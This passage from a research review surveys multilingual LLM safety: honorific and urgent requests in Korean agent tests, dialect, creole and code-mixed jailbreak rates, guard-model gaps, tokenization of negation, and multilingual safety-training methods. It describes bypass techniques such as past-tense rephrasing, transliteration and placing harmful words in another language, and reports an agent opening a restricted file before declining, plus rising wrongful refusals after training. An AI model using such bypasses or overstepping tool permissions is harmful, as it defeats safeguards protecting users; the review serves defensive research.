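The prompt's tone made a statistically significant difference only in Spanish, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. There, blunt challenges scored 0.068 points higher than friendly requests in the researchers' statistical test, and the gap was slightly larger in their table of scores. In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more than the prompt's own tone. It accounted for 11% of the variation, and answers scored 0.03 points higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one.

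Neither factor had a reliable effect in Hindi. Mehta and colleagues recommend deferential phrasing for Hindi, but only two of the five models did best with it. Some of the scoring tools, such as the Flesch readability formula, assume English text, which may partly explain the lower Hindi scores.

PLUM measured answer quality, not safety. The researchers excluded harmful requests, so the models had nothing to refuse.

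*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) tests safety directly in Korean, which marks respect through verb endings and special vocabulary. Kim wrote 52 harmful tasks and 52 related harmless ones, each in six forms. Three Qwen3 models received the tasks as agents with simulated tools for actions such as reading files and posting notices. The table shows how often, in percent, they broke a safety rule during the harmful tasks.

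| Form of the request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Honorific | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Indirect | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Citing a superior's orders | 1.9 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Urgent | 5.8 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Offering to take the blame | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Each percentage is based on 156 runs. Across the three models, neutral, honorific and indirect requests each led to 11 unsafe runs out of 468, so politeness made no overall difference. Urgent requests led to 49 unsafe runs.

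This is weak evidence about honorifics, because Kim's neutral requests already ended in an ordinary polite verb form. The honorific version only added a courteous sentence in front. None of the six forms used the casual speech of close friends. Native speakers rated the honorific form 5.0 on a five-point politeness scale and the other forms about 3.1 on average.

The urgency result is also uncertain. The urgent requests included an instruction to leave procedural checks until later, which could itself cause violations. When Kim removed that instruction, urgent requests still led to more violations than matched neutral ones in all three models, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In the tests with harmful tasks, the agents also received a label naming the form of the request, so we can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the label.

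The honorific sentence had a much larger effect on harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them when the request was neutral and 67.3% when it was honorific. The low completion rate may partly explain the model's perfect safety record on neutral requests. But completing more tasks didn't always mean more harm. When the user offered to take the blame, the same model completed 94.2% of the harmless tasks and broke a rule in only 0.6% of the harmful runs.

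Without tools, the models gave no unsafe answers in any form, according to a program that searched for typical phrases of refusal and compliance. Checking only the text can miss a violation. In one run with tools, Qwen3-8B declined the task in its final message after it had already opened a restricted file.

Models also confuse levels of politeness when they write. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that the assistants often mixed up two polite styles of Korean, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. A driver may find this odd or lose some trust in the assistant, but the mistake is unlikely to be dangerous.

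### When courtesy hides an emergency

Politeness could do more harm when it makes a serious complaint sound minor. Suppose that an older man who was brought up not to make a fuss writes to a health chatbot:

"Forgive me for troubling you. I have had a slight tightness in my chest since this morning. I'm sure it will pass."

His chest has felt tight for hours, and he may be saying "slight" and "it will pass" only out of politeness. A model could take "slight" as a measure of severity and "it will pass" as a sign of recovery, and tell him to rest. A model answering safely would tell him to get emergency help now, and ask whether he is short of breath or sweating and whether the feeling has spread to his arm or jaw.

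Models have trouble with polite words that aren't meant literally. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) used 450 role-plays to test five models on *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, even if they want some. The models responded appropriately in 34% to 42% of the situations that called for *taarof*, compared with 81.8% for native speakers. They did better in situations that called for directness, responding appropriately in 76% to 93% of them.

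Most of the *taarof* test was in English. Translating the situations into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, so people who write in Persian may get better responses than the main results suggest. The test also covered etiquette rather than medicine, but it shows that a polite reply doesn't prove the model understood. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% followed Persian custom.

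An interpreter in a clinic has to decide how to handle the same courtesies. Leaving out "forgive me for troubling you" is technically an omission, but the doctor loses no medical information. Turning "my chest is tight" into "a slight tightness" could delay treatment. The hospital studies by Flores and others didn't record changes in politeness separately, so they can't show how often these changes made a complaint seem less urgent or how the listener responded.

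### Dialects and creoles

Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, a local variety of English with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and other languages. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with hateful statements in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In one task, the models replied to a hateful remark, and most of them rarely produced hateful replies. In another, they had to turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet. The table shows the percentage of tweets that were hateful when the prompt included no examples.

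| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |
| Average | 11.1 | 42.9 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 44.8 |

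Singlish shares most of its vocabulary with English, yet its average is close to that of Tamil, which is unrelated to English and uses a different script. The resemblance to English probably did more to help the models understand the statements than to make them refuse. SEA-LION and SeaLLM, two models adapted for Southeast Asia, were not consistently safer than the others.

Part of the gap may arise because the Singlish statements contain local slurs and expressions and aren't simply translations of the English set. The rates also depend heavily on the surrounding text. After the researchers added two examples of hateful tweets, Llama's rate in Singlish rose to 76.7%, while GPT-4o mini's fell to 0.4%. The examples may have made the request look more like those GPT-4o mini had learned to refuse.

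In a third task, the models had to fill a blank in a hateful sentence with a social group or answer "I am not sure". All six named a group more often in Singlish than in English, and Mistral's rate rose from 18% in English to 99% in Singlish. But 82% of Mistral's English answers were invalid, and the researchers counted those as neutral. Its gap therefore reflects both bias and a difference in how often it gave a usable answer.

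Nigerian Pidgin is a creole, a full language formed through contact between other languages, and most of its vocabulary comes from English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Pidgin and Yoruba. Most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in both languages than in English. When models failed to give a useful answer in Yoruba, it was mainly because of poor comprehension rather than a safeguard. In Pidgin, requests involving cultural stereotypes got past safeguards most consistently. Together with the Singlish results, this suggests that a model can become able to write insults in a language variety before it learns to refuse requests in it.

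Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in writing and formal settings, and regional dialects in daily life. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into the standard language and five regional varieties: Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan. This design is better than the Singapore study's because each request keeps its intent when the variety changes.

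The effect of dialect depended on the model. The models that were safest in standard Arabic mostly remained the safest in the dialects, but a model's score in standard Arabic didn't predict whether a dialect would make it more or less safe. Even when a model's average safety score held steady, its score for one kind of harm could drop sharply.

Filters also work less well in some dialects. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. They trained several classifiers and scored them with F1, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its labels are right (1 is perfect). The best one scored 0.96 in standard Arabic and 0.85 in Moroccan at separating harmful from harmless prompts. It scored 0.91 in standard Arabic and 0.69 in Moroccan at identifying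 the kind of harm.

The classifier scored 0.95 on Algerian, which had fewer than half as many examples as Moroccan, so a shortage of examples in this dataset doesn't explain the Moroccan result. The Algerian test was probably easier because all the harmless prompts were about adult content and none of the harmful ones were. A classifier could separate them by topic alone. The Moroccan prompts included harmless and harmful questions on the same topics, such as self-harm. The standard Arabic prompts also mixed the two within topics, which makes the gap between Moroccan and standard Arabic more convincing.

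Zaghouani and colleagues also gave 500 harmful prompts to seven chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that only 0.2% to 4.6% of the answers were unsafe. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and a person who relabelled 242 of them disagreed with it on 22%. That disagreement is far larger than the differences between the models' unsafe rates. The researchers consider these rates conservative.

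### When people mix languages

Models can answer less accurately when a question mixes languages. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, tested 11 models on difficult factual questions that mixed English with one of 12 other languages. Scores were about 11% lower on average than for the same questions in English. GPT-4.1 dropped from 40.1 to 36.8 out of 100, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 22.3 to 16.5.

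This finding is compatible with the African results, in which mixing in English helped most models understand requests, because the comparisons differ. Winata and colleagues compared mixed text with pure English, while Akinode and colleagues compared it with text entirely in an African language. A mixed sentence can be harder for a model than English but easier than Yoruba.

Language models wrote the mixed-language questions, and native speakers rated a sample of them. The raters found the questions most natural when they used non-English grammar, but the tested models scored slightly higher when the grammar was English. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 24.1 with English grammar and 21.1 with non-English grammar. Tests built on English sentences with a few foreign words may therefore overstate how well models understand real bilingual speech.

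Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested four guard models in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. The table gives the models' F1 scores, here out of 100, on harmful requests from Deng's set.

| Guard model | English | Other languages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
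| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

Because all the requests were harmful, we can estimate how many each guard caught. MD-Judge caught about 86% in English, 33% in mixed text and 23% in other languages. Three of the four guards did at least as well on mixed requests as on those in other languages, probably because they could recognize some of the English words. Yang and colleagues instead emphasize the drop from English to mixed text.

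Aegis-Defensive scored high, but it also often flagged harmless text in lower-resource languages on another dataset. All four guards are now old. The mixed requests were also artificial, because GPT-4 made them by combining versions of a request in different languages into one prompt, which few people would write.

When a message mixes languages, which words are in English may matter more than how many. A Swahili speaker might write *nina chest pain tangu asubuhi* ("I have chest pain since morning"), and a model with poor Swahili can still recognize the symptom. If the same person writes "I've had *kizunguzungu* since this morning", most of the sentence is in English, but the model has to know that *kizunguzungu* means dizziness.

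Mixing languages can also make a model more or less likely to refuse, depending on which words are in English. If the words that reveal the harm are in English, a mixed request may resemble the examples from safety training more closely than a full translation does. If those words are in the other language, the English part may look innocent. *Minionese* mixed languages in this second way. Better comprehension can also make a model less safe if it had avoided harmful answers only because it misunderstood the requests, which may be what happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

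### What a test of one wording can miss

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) shows that, even in English, rewording a harmful request can change whether a model answers safely. Researchers gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and several rewordings that kept the meaning. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one rewording.

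None of the rewordings was consistently the most dangerous, and most of the statistically reliable effects made models safer. The average rate of unsafe answers can therefore look stable even when different requests produce them in each version. Chance doesn't explain these differences, because repeating the standard wording five times, with the models set to remove randomness, produced no new unsafe answers.

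Kim found a similar pattern in Korean. Qwen3-32B broke a rule on 12 of the 52 harmful tasks in one form and on 21 in at least one of the four forms in a follow-up test. Some of that increase comes from having four times as many attempts, since those runs included randomness.

None of these studies compares a respectful and a casual version of the same harmful request in a lower-resource language. Javanese would be an obvious language to test first, because its speakers choose many of their words according to whom they are talking to. The studies also don't measure whether patients who apologize for their symptoms get less urgent advice. A developer who has tested a model only in the formal Swahili of news sites doesn't know how it will respond to Sheng, the mixture of Swahili and English that many young people speak in Nairobi.

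## Do word forms and scripts make some languages riskier?

When a language puts "not" inside a verb, a model can miss it, especially if it was trained on little text in that language. Nobody seems to have shown that such word forms also weaken refusals. Safeguards often fail in Yoruba, whose verbs hardly change form, so complicated words can't be the main cause there. An unfamiliar script is a separate problem, because a tokenizer may break even a simple word into fragments.

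### What one word can hold

Turkish speakers build a verb by adding endings one after another. *Kullandı* means "she used it" and *kullanmadı* means "she didn't use it". The endings can also show how the speaker knows something. A father who says *kullanmamış* about his daughter's inhaler means that she apparently didn't use it, going by what he heard or worked out afterwards. The translation "she didn't use it" sounds complete but loses his uncertainty.

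In isiZulu, *ngiphuza* means "I drink" and *angiphuzi* means "I don't drink". *Ngi-* marks "I", while the prefix *a-* and the last vowel both mark the negative. Amharic also puts negation on both sides of the verb, so *bella* ("he ate") becomes *albellam* ("he didn't eat"). Yoruba mostly marks the subject and negation with separate short words, as English does.

Most tokenizers do not account for word structure. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of Turkish, notes that frequency-based tokenizers split rarer words at points unrelated to their meaningful parts.

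### How a tokenizer can obscure "not"

The Turkish ending *-ma-* can mean "not", or it can turn a verb into a noun, much as "-ing" does in English. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared how two tokenizers split a word of each kind.

| Word | Meaningful parts | Goldfish tokenizer | ParalleLM tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *duymadı*, "didn't hear" | *duy* (hear) + *ma* (not) + *dı* (past) | duyma + dı | duy + madı |
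| *duymayı*, "hearing" (as an object) | *duy* (hear) + *ma* (makes a noun) + *yı* (object) | duyma + yı | duy + mayı |

With the Goldfish tokenizer, both words start with the same token, *duyma*, although only one is negative. The model needs the next token to distinguish them. The ParalleLM tokenizer joins *-ma-* to the ending after it, so *madı* always marks a negative past and the model can learn that directly.

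If a model missed the negative in *duymadı* ("didn't hear"), it would read the word as *duydu* ("heard"). If a nurse wrote that a patient didn't hear the instructions, the model would read that the patient heard them.

Güven and colleagues tested whether models give a correct Turkish sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a required negative removed. For example, *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* means "Ahmet didn't do anything", and replacing *yapmadı* with the positive *yaptı* makes it as odd as "Ahmet did anything". Guessing would score 50%. A small Goldfish model trained only on Turkish scored 62.7%, while the ParalleLM model scored 75.5% with less training text.

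The researchers suggest that the tokenizers caused this difference. This is reasonable, but the two models also learned from different texts. A proper test would train the same model twice on the same text and change only the tokenizer.

The test also depends on *hiçbir şey* ("anything"), which needs a negative verb and so exposes the mistake. Most sentences contain no such clue. *İlacı kullanmadı* ("she didn't use the medicine") and *İlacı kullandı* ("she used the medicine") are both grammatical, so the grammar would not reveal that a model had confused them.

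Both tokenizers were trained only on Turkish, and a tokenizer trained mostly on English would usually split Turkish words into more pieces. But even a tokenizer made for a single language misses many boundaries between the meaningful parts of words. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) tested the Goldfish tokenizers on words with at least three such parts. The Turkish tokenizer found 33% of the boundaries between a stem and its first ending and 28% of those between one ending and the next, compared with 86% and 45% for the English tokenizer.

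Poelman and colleagues argue that missing a boundary between two endings may do more damage than missing one between a stem and an ending, because endings are short and losing a letter or two can make them unrecognizable. *Duymadı* may be an exception, because the tokenizer that joined its two endings seems to have worked better than the one that joined the negative to the stem.

### Do models understand negation in these languages?

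Larger models do well on the Turkish test. Güven and colleagues tested 12 multilingual models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages. The table shows these models' average scores in six languages, along with the scores of small Goldfish models, each trained on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text in one language. The text sizes are adjusted for how much storage each language needs.

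| Language | Usual form of "not" | Multilingual models | 100 MB model | 1 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Separate word | 98.5% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Persian | Prefix | 94.8% | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Turkish | Inside the verb | 94.6% | 62.7% | 93.2% |
| Czech | Prefix | 90.3% | 74.5% | 92.4% |
| Dutch | Separate word | 88.8% | 66.6% | 86.6% |
| Icelandic | Separate word | 77.7% | 76.6% | 91.5% |

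The Turkish model did worse than any other when trained on 100 megabytes of text, but it matched the English model when trained on ten times as much. The Turkish negative therefore seems harder to learn from a small amount of text, but the difficulty mostly goes away with more. The multilingual models did worst in Icelandic, where "not" is the separate word *ekki*, though that result comes from only 47 pairs.

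We shouldn't read much into small differences between languages. The pairs aren't translations of one another, and the Dutch ones come from a specialist dictionary of expressions that need a negative, which may make them harder. The test also measures whether a model prefers a correct sentence, and a model that does could still give bad advice.

Once models recognize a negative, they seem to represent it in much the same way across languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found a direction for negation in the activations of six open models, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. A direction taken from one language could add or remove negation in another. The main experiments covered English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, which mostly negate with separate words. If languages like Turkish share this representation, the weak point is probably the earlier step of piecing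 the negative together from its tokens.

English provides some evidence that the form of a negative matters even when a model knows the language well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed sharply depending on whether the same negation was a prefix, as in "impossible", or the word "not", as in "not possible". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) added words such as "useless" and "hardly" to a test that had used only explicit negatives. The small model Qwen3-4B then lost more accuracy on some tasks, while Llama 2 lost less.

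Mistakes with negation can be dangerous. The benchmark on probability operators cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) that gave open models ethical decisions worded with negatives. The models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time with a simple negative and 100% of the time with a compound one. Safety instructions also often depend on a single negative. On a Turkish medicine label, *kullanın* means "use" and *kullanmayın* means "do not use".

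### When a question becomes a statement

An interpreter can keep every important word and still turn a question into a statement. In *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, Torkpoor, Fioretos and colleagues (2022) recorded 19 dementia assessments with interpreters at a memory clinic in southern Sweden. In one, a clinician working through a questionnaire about anxiety and depression asked in Swedish whether the patient had lost interest in their looks. The interpreter said in Arabic, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient answered "no", and the interpreter passed that on.

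The clinician took "no" as an answer to the question, meaning that the patient still cares. But the patient was replying to the interpreter's statement, so "no" could have meant "no, that's wrong" or "no, I don't". The clinician had no reason to ask again and may have missed a possible symptom of depression.

A model could make the same mistake with a transcript. In many spoken varieties of Arabic, a yes-or-no question can have the same words as a statement and differ only in intonation, which speech recognition may not preserve. Turkish marks such questions with a separate word, so *kullandın mı?* means "did you use it?" and *kullandın* means "you used it". If the software misses *mı*, a doctor's question becomes a statement about what the patient did.

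### Refusals and the past tense

Tense can affect refusals as well as comprehension. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many leading models would answer harmful requests they normally refused if the requests were rephrased in the past tense. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes this as a failure of refusal training to generalize, and notes that the past tense bypassed refusals much more effectively than the future tense. One likely reason is that questions about the past sound like history questions.

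The fix proposed at the time was to add past-tense examples to safety training. Developers have had two years to do this, but it is unclear how much of this weakness remains in the newest models.

A fix in English might not carry over to other languages. Turkish has one past ending for what the speaker witnessed and another for what they heard or inferred, so a model trained on one ending may not respond the same way to the other. Mandarin verbs have no tense endings, and speakers often rely on context to show when something happened. A translated past-tense test would therefore measure something slightly different in each language.

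### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens in translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. All 11 tokenizers in the main comparison used more tokens per word in each of these languages than in English. The table shows the results for GPT-5's tokenizer, alongside average accuracy on three sets of test questions for GPT-4o, which uses the same family of tokenizer.

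| Language | Tokens per word | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.64 | 69.1% |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 74.4% |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 63.6% |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 59.3% |

English needed 1.22 tokens per word. Somide found no link between token counts and accuracy across the 15 languages with both figures (a correlation of 0.04). Wolof and Swahili need almost the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o was twice as accurate in Swahili as in Wolof. Somide thinks the amount of training text explains the difference.

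By contrast, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, found that models were less accurate where words took more tokens. They tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and 16 African languages, and the pattern held for all 50 combinations of model and subject. The steepest drop was 18.5 percentage points for each extra token per word, for a large Llama model answering economics questions.

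Only 24 of the 50 results were statistically significant, and 12 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. For GPT-4o, one of the five results was significant before the correction and none were after it. The two studies therefore disagree less about GPT-4o than their conclusions suggest. The published statistics are also consistent with 17 data points, one more than the 16 languages. If the extra point is English, which has low token counts and high scores, including it would make every drop look steeper.

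Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of token counts from the effect of the amount of training text. When a language rarely appears in the training data, its words break into more pieces and the model learns less about it, and either could lower accuracy.

Tokens per word is also a misleading measure of how many tokens a language needs to express the same content. Zulu speakers write "I love her" as one word, *ngiyamthanda*, while speakers of Sesotho, a related language, write the same parts as four words, *ke a mo rata*. Somide reports 2.75 tokens per word for Zulu and 1.70 for Sesotho, and attributes the difference to Sesotho's simpler word structure, but spelling conventions probably explain much of it. Comparing Zulu with English this way is misleading for the same reason, because a Zulu translation usually has fewer words than the English original.

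Higher token counts can still cause problems in a long conversation. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and Somide calculates that a limit of 128,000 would hold about 105,000 words of English but 14,000 of Amharic. An app that drops the oldest messages to save space would start dropping them sooner in Amharic, and might lose a patient's early mention of an allergy.

### Script is a separate problem

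Amharic needs so many tokens mainly because of its script. A computer stores a plain Latin letter as one byte and an Ethiopic character, which stands for a syllable, as three. In Ethiopic script, *albellam* has five characters, or 15 bytes. If a tokenizer had no tokens for these characters, it would split the word into 15 pieces.

Somide's results help separate the effects of script and grammar on token counts because they compare the same language across tokenizers or scripts. Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word with GPT-5's tokenizer but 3.04 with Gemma 4's, which appears to include many more Ethiopic characters. Bambara, a West African language, takes 2.41 tokens per word in Latin letters and 10.86 in N'Ko, an alphabet created for the languages of its family.

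Accents can have a smaller effect of the same kind. Yoruba words take more tokens than Swahili ones, although Yoruba grammar packs much less into each word, probably because Yoruba spelling marks tone with accents and puts dots under some letters. Many people leave these marks out when they type, which uses fewer tokens but makes different words look the same. Without its accent, *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") becomes *ọkọ* ("husband").

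A different script doesn't have to be a problem if the model was trained on enough text in it. Hindi and Urdu share most of their everyday grammar but use different scripts. In Güven and colleagues' test, the multilingual models averaged 95.8% in Hindi and 94.2% in Urdu.

### Understood but not refused, or not understood at all

People whose language uses another script often type it in Latin letters because that is easier on a phone. A model's training data may include plenty of romanised Hindi from online comments and chats, while its safety examples are in English or in standard Hindi script. The model could then understand a harmful request in romanised Hindi without refusing it. Guard models could have the same gap if their developers trained them only on standard spelling.

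When the combination of language and script is rarer, the model may not understand the request at all, in which case it will deflect. Romanised text can also mislead a model because it looks like English. In romanised Hindi, *do goli* means "two tablets", but *do* is also one of the most common English verbs, so a model that doesn't recognise the Hindi could miss the dose.

These two failures call for different responses, but success rates often don't distinguish them. Ifebi and colleagues found that transliterated requests frequently got past the small models they tested, but some of those answers may have been deflections. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* had each model first summarize lower-resource-language requests in English. Doing the same with transliterated requests would help show which failure had occurred.

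Amharic appears to be closer to the second case, since most of the Amharic answers that native speakers labelled for *TukaBench* were deflections. Script can't be the whole explanation, though, because about half of the Igbo answers were also deflections, and Igbo uses Latin letters.

### Is it the grammar or the shortage of text?

Languages with complicated word forms often have little text on the web, so a model that does badly in Zulu could be struggling with the word forms or the shortage of text. Researchers have tried to separate the two by comparing agglutinative languages with fusional ones. In an agglutinative language such as Turkish or Swahili, each part of a word usually has one meaning. In a fusional language such as Spanish, a single ending can mark several things. For example, the *-o* in *hablo* ("I speak") marks both "I" and the present tense.

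Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages, even when each model has trained on the same number of tokens. They then looked at the Goldfish models, whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that no language is harder to learn because of how it builds words.

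That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Poelman and colleagues object that perplexity isn't comparable between languages with different tokenizers. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) supports their objection: it tested 50 small models trained on translations of the same text into ten languages, and found that perplexity tended to look better when a tokenizer cut the text into more pieces. This happens because perplexity is an average over tokens.

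The effect is large enough that it could hide a real difference in Arnett and Bergen's results. Earlier in their study, they found that agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content. That alone could lower a perplexity of around 140 by about a sixth, while the gap they were testing was only 8%.

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that the difficulty of complex word forms depends on the tokenizer and the amount of text. The Turkish negation results fit this view best. The small model did poorly when trained on 100 megabytes of text and well when trained on a gigabyte, although the grammar was the same.

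None of this research measured refusals. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which tested two models and found that safeguards against jailbreaks were particularly weak in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of them, with only about half of the answers acceptable. All three languages attach strings of prefixes or suffixes to their verbs, but word forms can't be the whole explanation. The two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and because the grammar was the same for both, much of that difference must come from how their developers built and trained them.

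Other comparisons also suggest that grammar is not the main cause. Turkish and Swahili build words in similar ways, but Turkish has far more text on the web. In *Minionese*, Swahili requests got past two of the models unusually often, even within a group of languages that included Turkish. Yoruba and Swahili are both lower-resource languages, but Yoruba has much simpler verbs. Native speakers in the *TukaBench* study found that models refused harmful requests less than half as often in Yoruba as in Swahili. If complicated verbs were the main danger, models should have refused less often in Swahili.

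These comparisons are rough because each model also had different amounts of safety training in each language. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on equal amounts of matching text in Finnish, Turkish and Swahili, then give each copy the same refusal examples, translated by native speakers. If the three copies refused equally often, Swahili's weaker safeguards would probably be due to a lack of data. The experiment would also need a language with simple word forms, such as Yoruba, because Finnish, Turkish and Swahili all have complicated ones.

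Nobody appears to have done this. The matched models in *Apples to Apples?* include Finnish and Turkish but not Swahili, and they were trained only to predict text, so they never learned to refuse requests.

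## What reduces the risk?

Safety training in more languages can sharply reduce harmful answers, at least in small open models, but some models then refuse more harmless requests. Guard models can catch some of what the main model misses. Neither measure helps much when a model misreads a patient's idiom, because the model has to recognize the expression or prompt the patient to explain it.

### Training on filled-in templates

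Neuwinger and colleagues get around models' reluctance to translate harmful requests by separating a request's wording from the few words that make it harmful. Their method, MSafeTemp, has five steps:

1. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, which leaves a template.
2. The model translates the template and writes two paraphrases of it in each language.
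3. It fills the blanks in the new language with either harmful or harmless terms. Some versions use local groups, events or institutions.
4. A different model checks that each result reads naturally and that its harmful or harmless label is still right.
5. Developers train a chat model to refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones.

For example, a template about how to obtain something could mention an illegal drug in one version and a bus ticket in another. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, the model can't learn to refuse based on the phrasing alone.

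The researchers turned 2,000 English requests into training data in 44 languages and trained several open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on it. The table shows results, in percent, for four chat models before and after this training. The first two columns of results come from a separate set of requests in up to 60 languages, and the last from a standard set of school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Maths score |
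|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Harmful answers fell in every model, and by nearly as much in languages missing from the training data. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo refused seven times as many as before. All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in maths, perhaps because of the general training examples the researchers mixed in.

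The researchers built the test of wrongful refusals with the same method as the training data, though from different English requests, so it may understate how often the trained model wrongly refuses. On OR-Bench, a separate test, Llama's refusal rate on supposedly harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of those refusals were probably right, since the researchers' judge model classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests as harmful.

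MSafeTemp addresses missed refusals by teaching a model when to decline a request in Swahili, but it doesn't teach what Swahili idioms mean.

### Learning from the model's own English

Developers can use a model that refuses well in English to train that same model to refuse in other languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student.

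When a harmful request is in Javanese, the student gets only the Javanese text. The teacher also gets the request in English, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Javanese. One of the two copies generates an answer, and at each token the researchers compare the probabilities that both copies give to every possible next token. They then adjust only the student, moving its probabilities toward the teacher's.

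Some tokens matter more than others, because a few words near the start of an answer can decide whether it becomes a refusal. The method therefore gives each token a weight:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

The teacher's confidence runs from 0 to 1 and is high when one token is much more likely than the alternatives. If the teacher's top token is the Javanese for "can't", with a confidence of 0.9, and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.72. If both copies favor a comma, and the student gives it a probability of 0.95, the weight at the same teacher confidence is only 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where the student is likely to depart from a confident refusal.

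The table shows the percentage of failed answers to Deng and colleagues' harmful requests after the student was trained on its own answers. The researchers trained it in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but not in Javanese or Swahili.

| Language | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 14.0 → 2.2 | 22.2 → 3.8 |
| Javanese | 39.4 → 5.1 | 19.7 → 16.8 |
| Swahili | 69.5 → 4.1 | 94.9 → 67.6 |
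| Average of ten languages | 21.2 → 2.0 | 21.7 → 10.0 |

Qin and colleagues count nonsensical and irrelevant answers as failures, along with unsafe ones, so Qwen's high failure rate in Swahili overstates how often it answered unsafely. In a version of the method that trained on the teacher's answers, 63.8% of Qwen's Swahili answers failed: 6.7% were unsafe and 57.1% were unusable. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili. Even after the training had worked, it would be of little help to a Swahili speaker in distress.

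The method needs no written answers in any language. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating such answers at $650 for ordinary training and $1,200 for the paired answers that preference training needs. The method does need good translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English. Llama's scores for general knowledge and maths stayed about the same. The main experiments didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which is a serious gap for a method that trains on requests from a safety benchmark.

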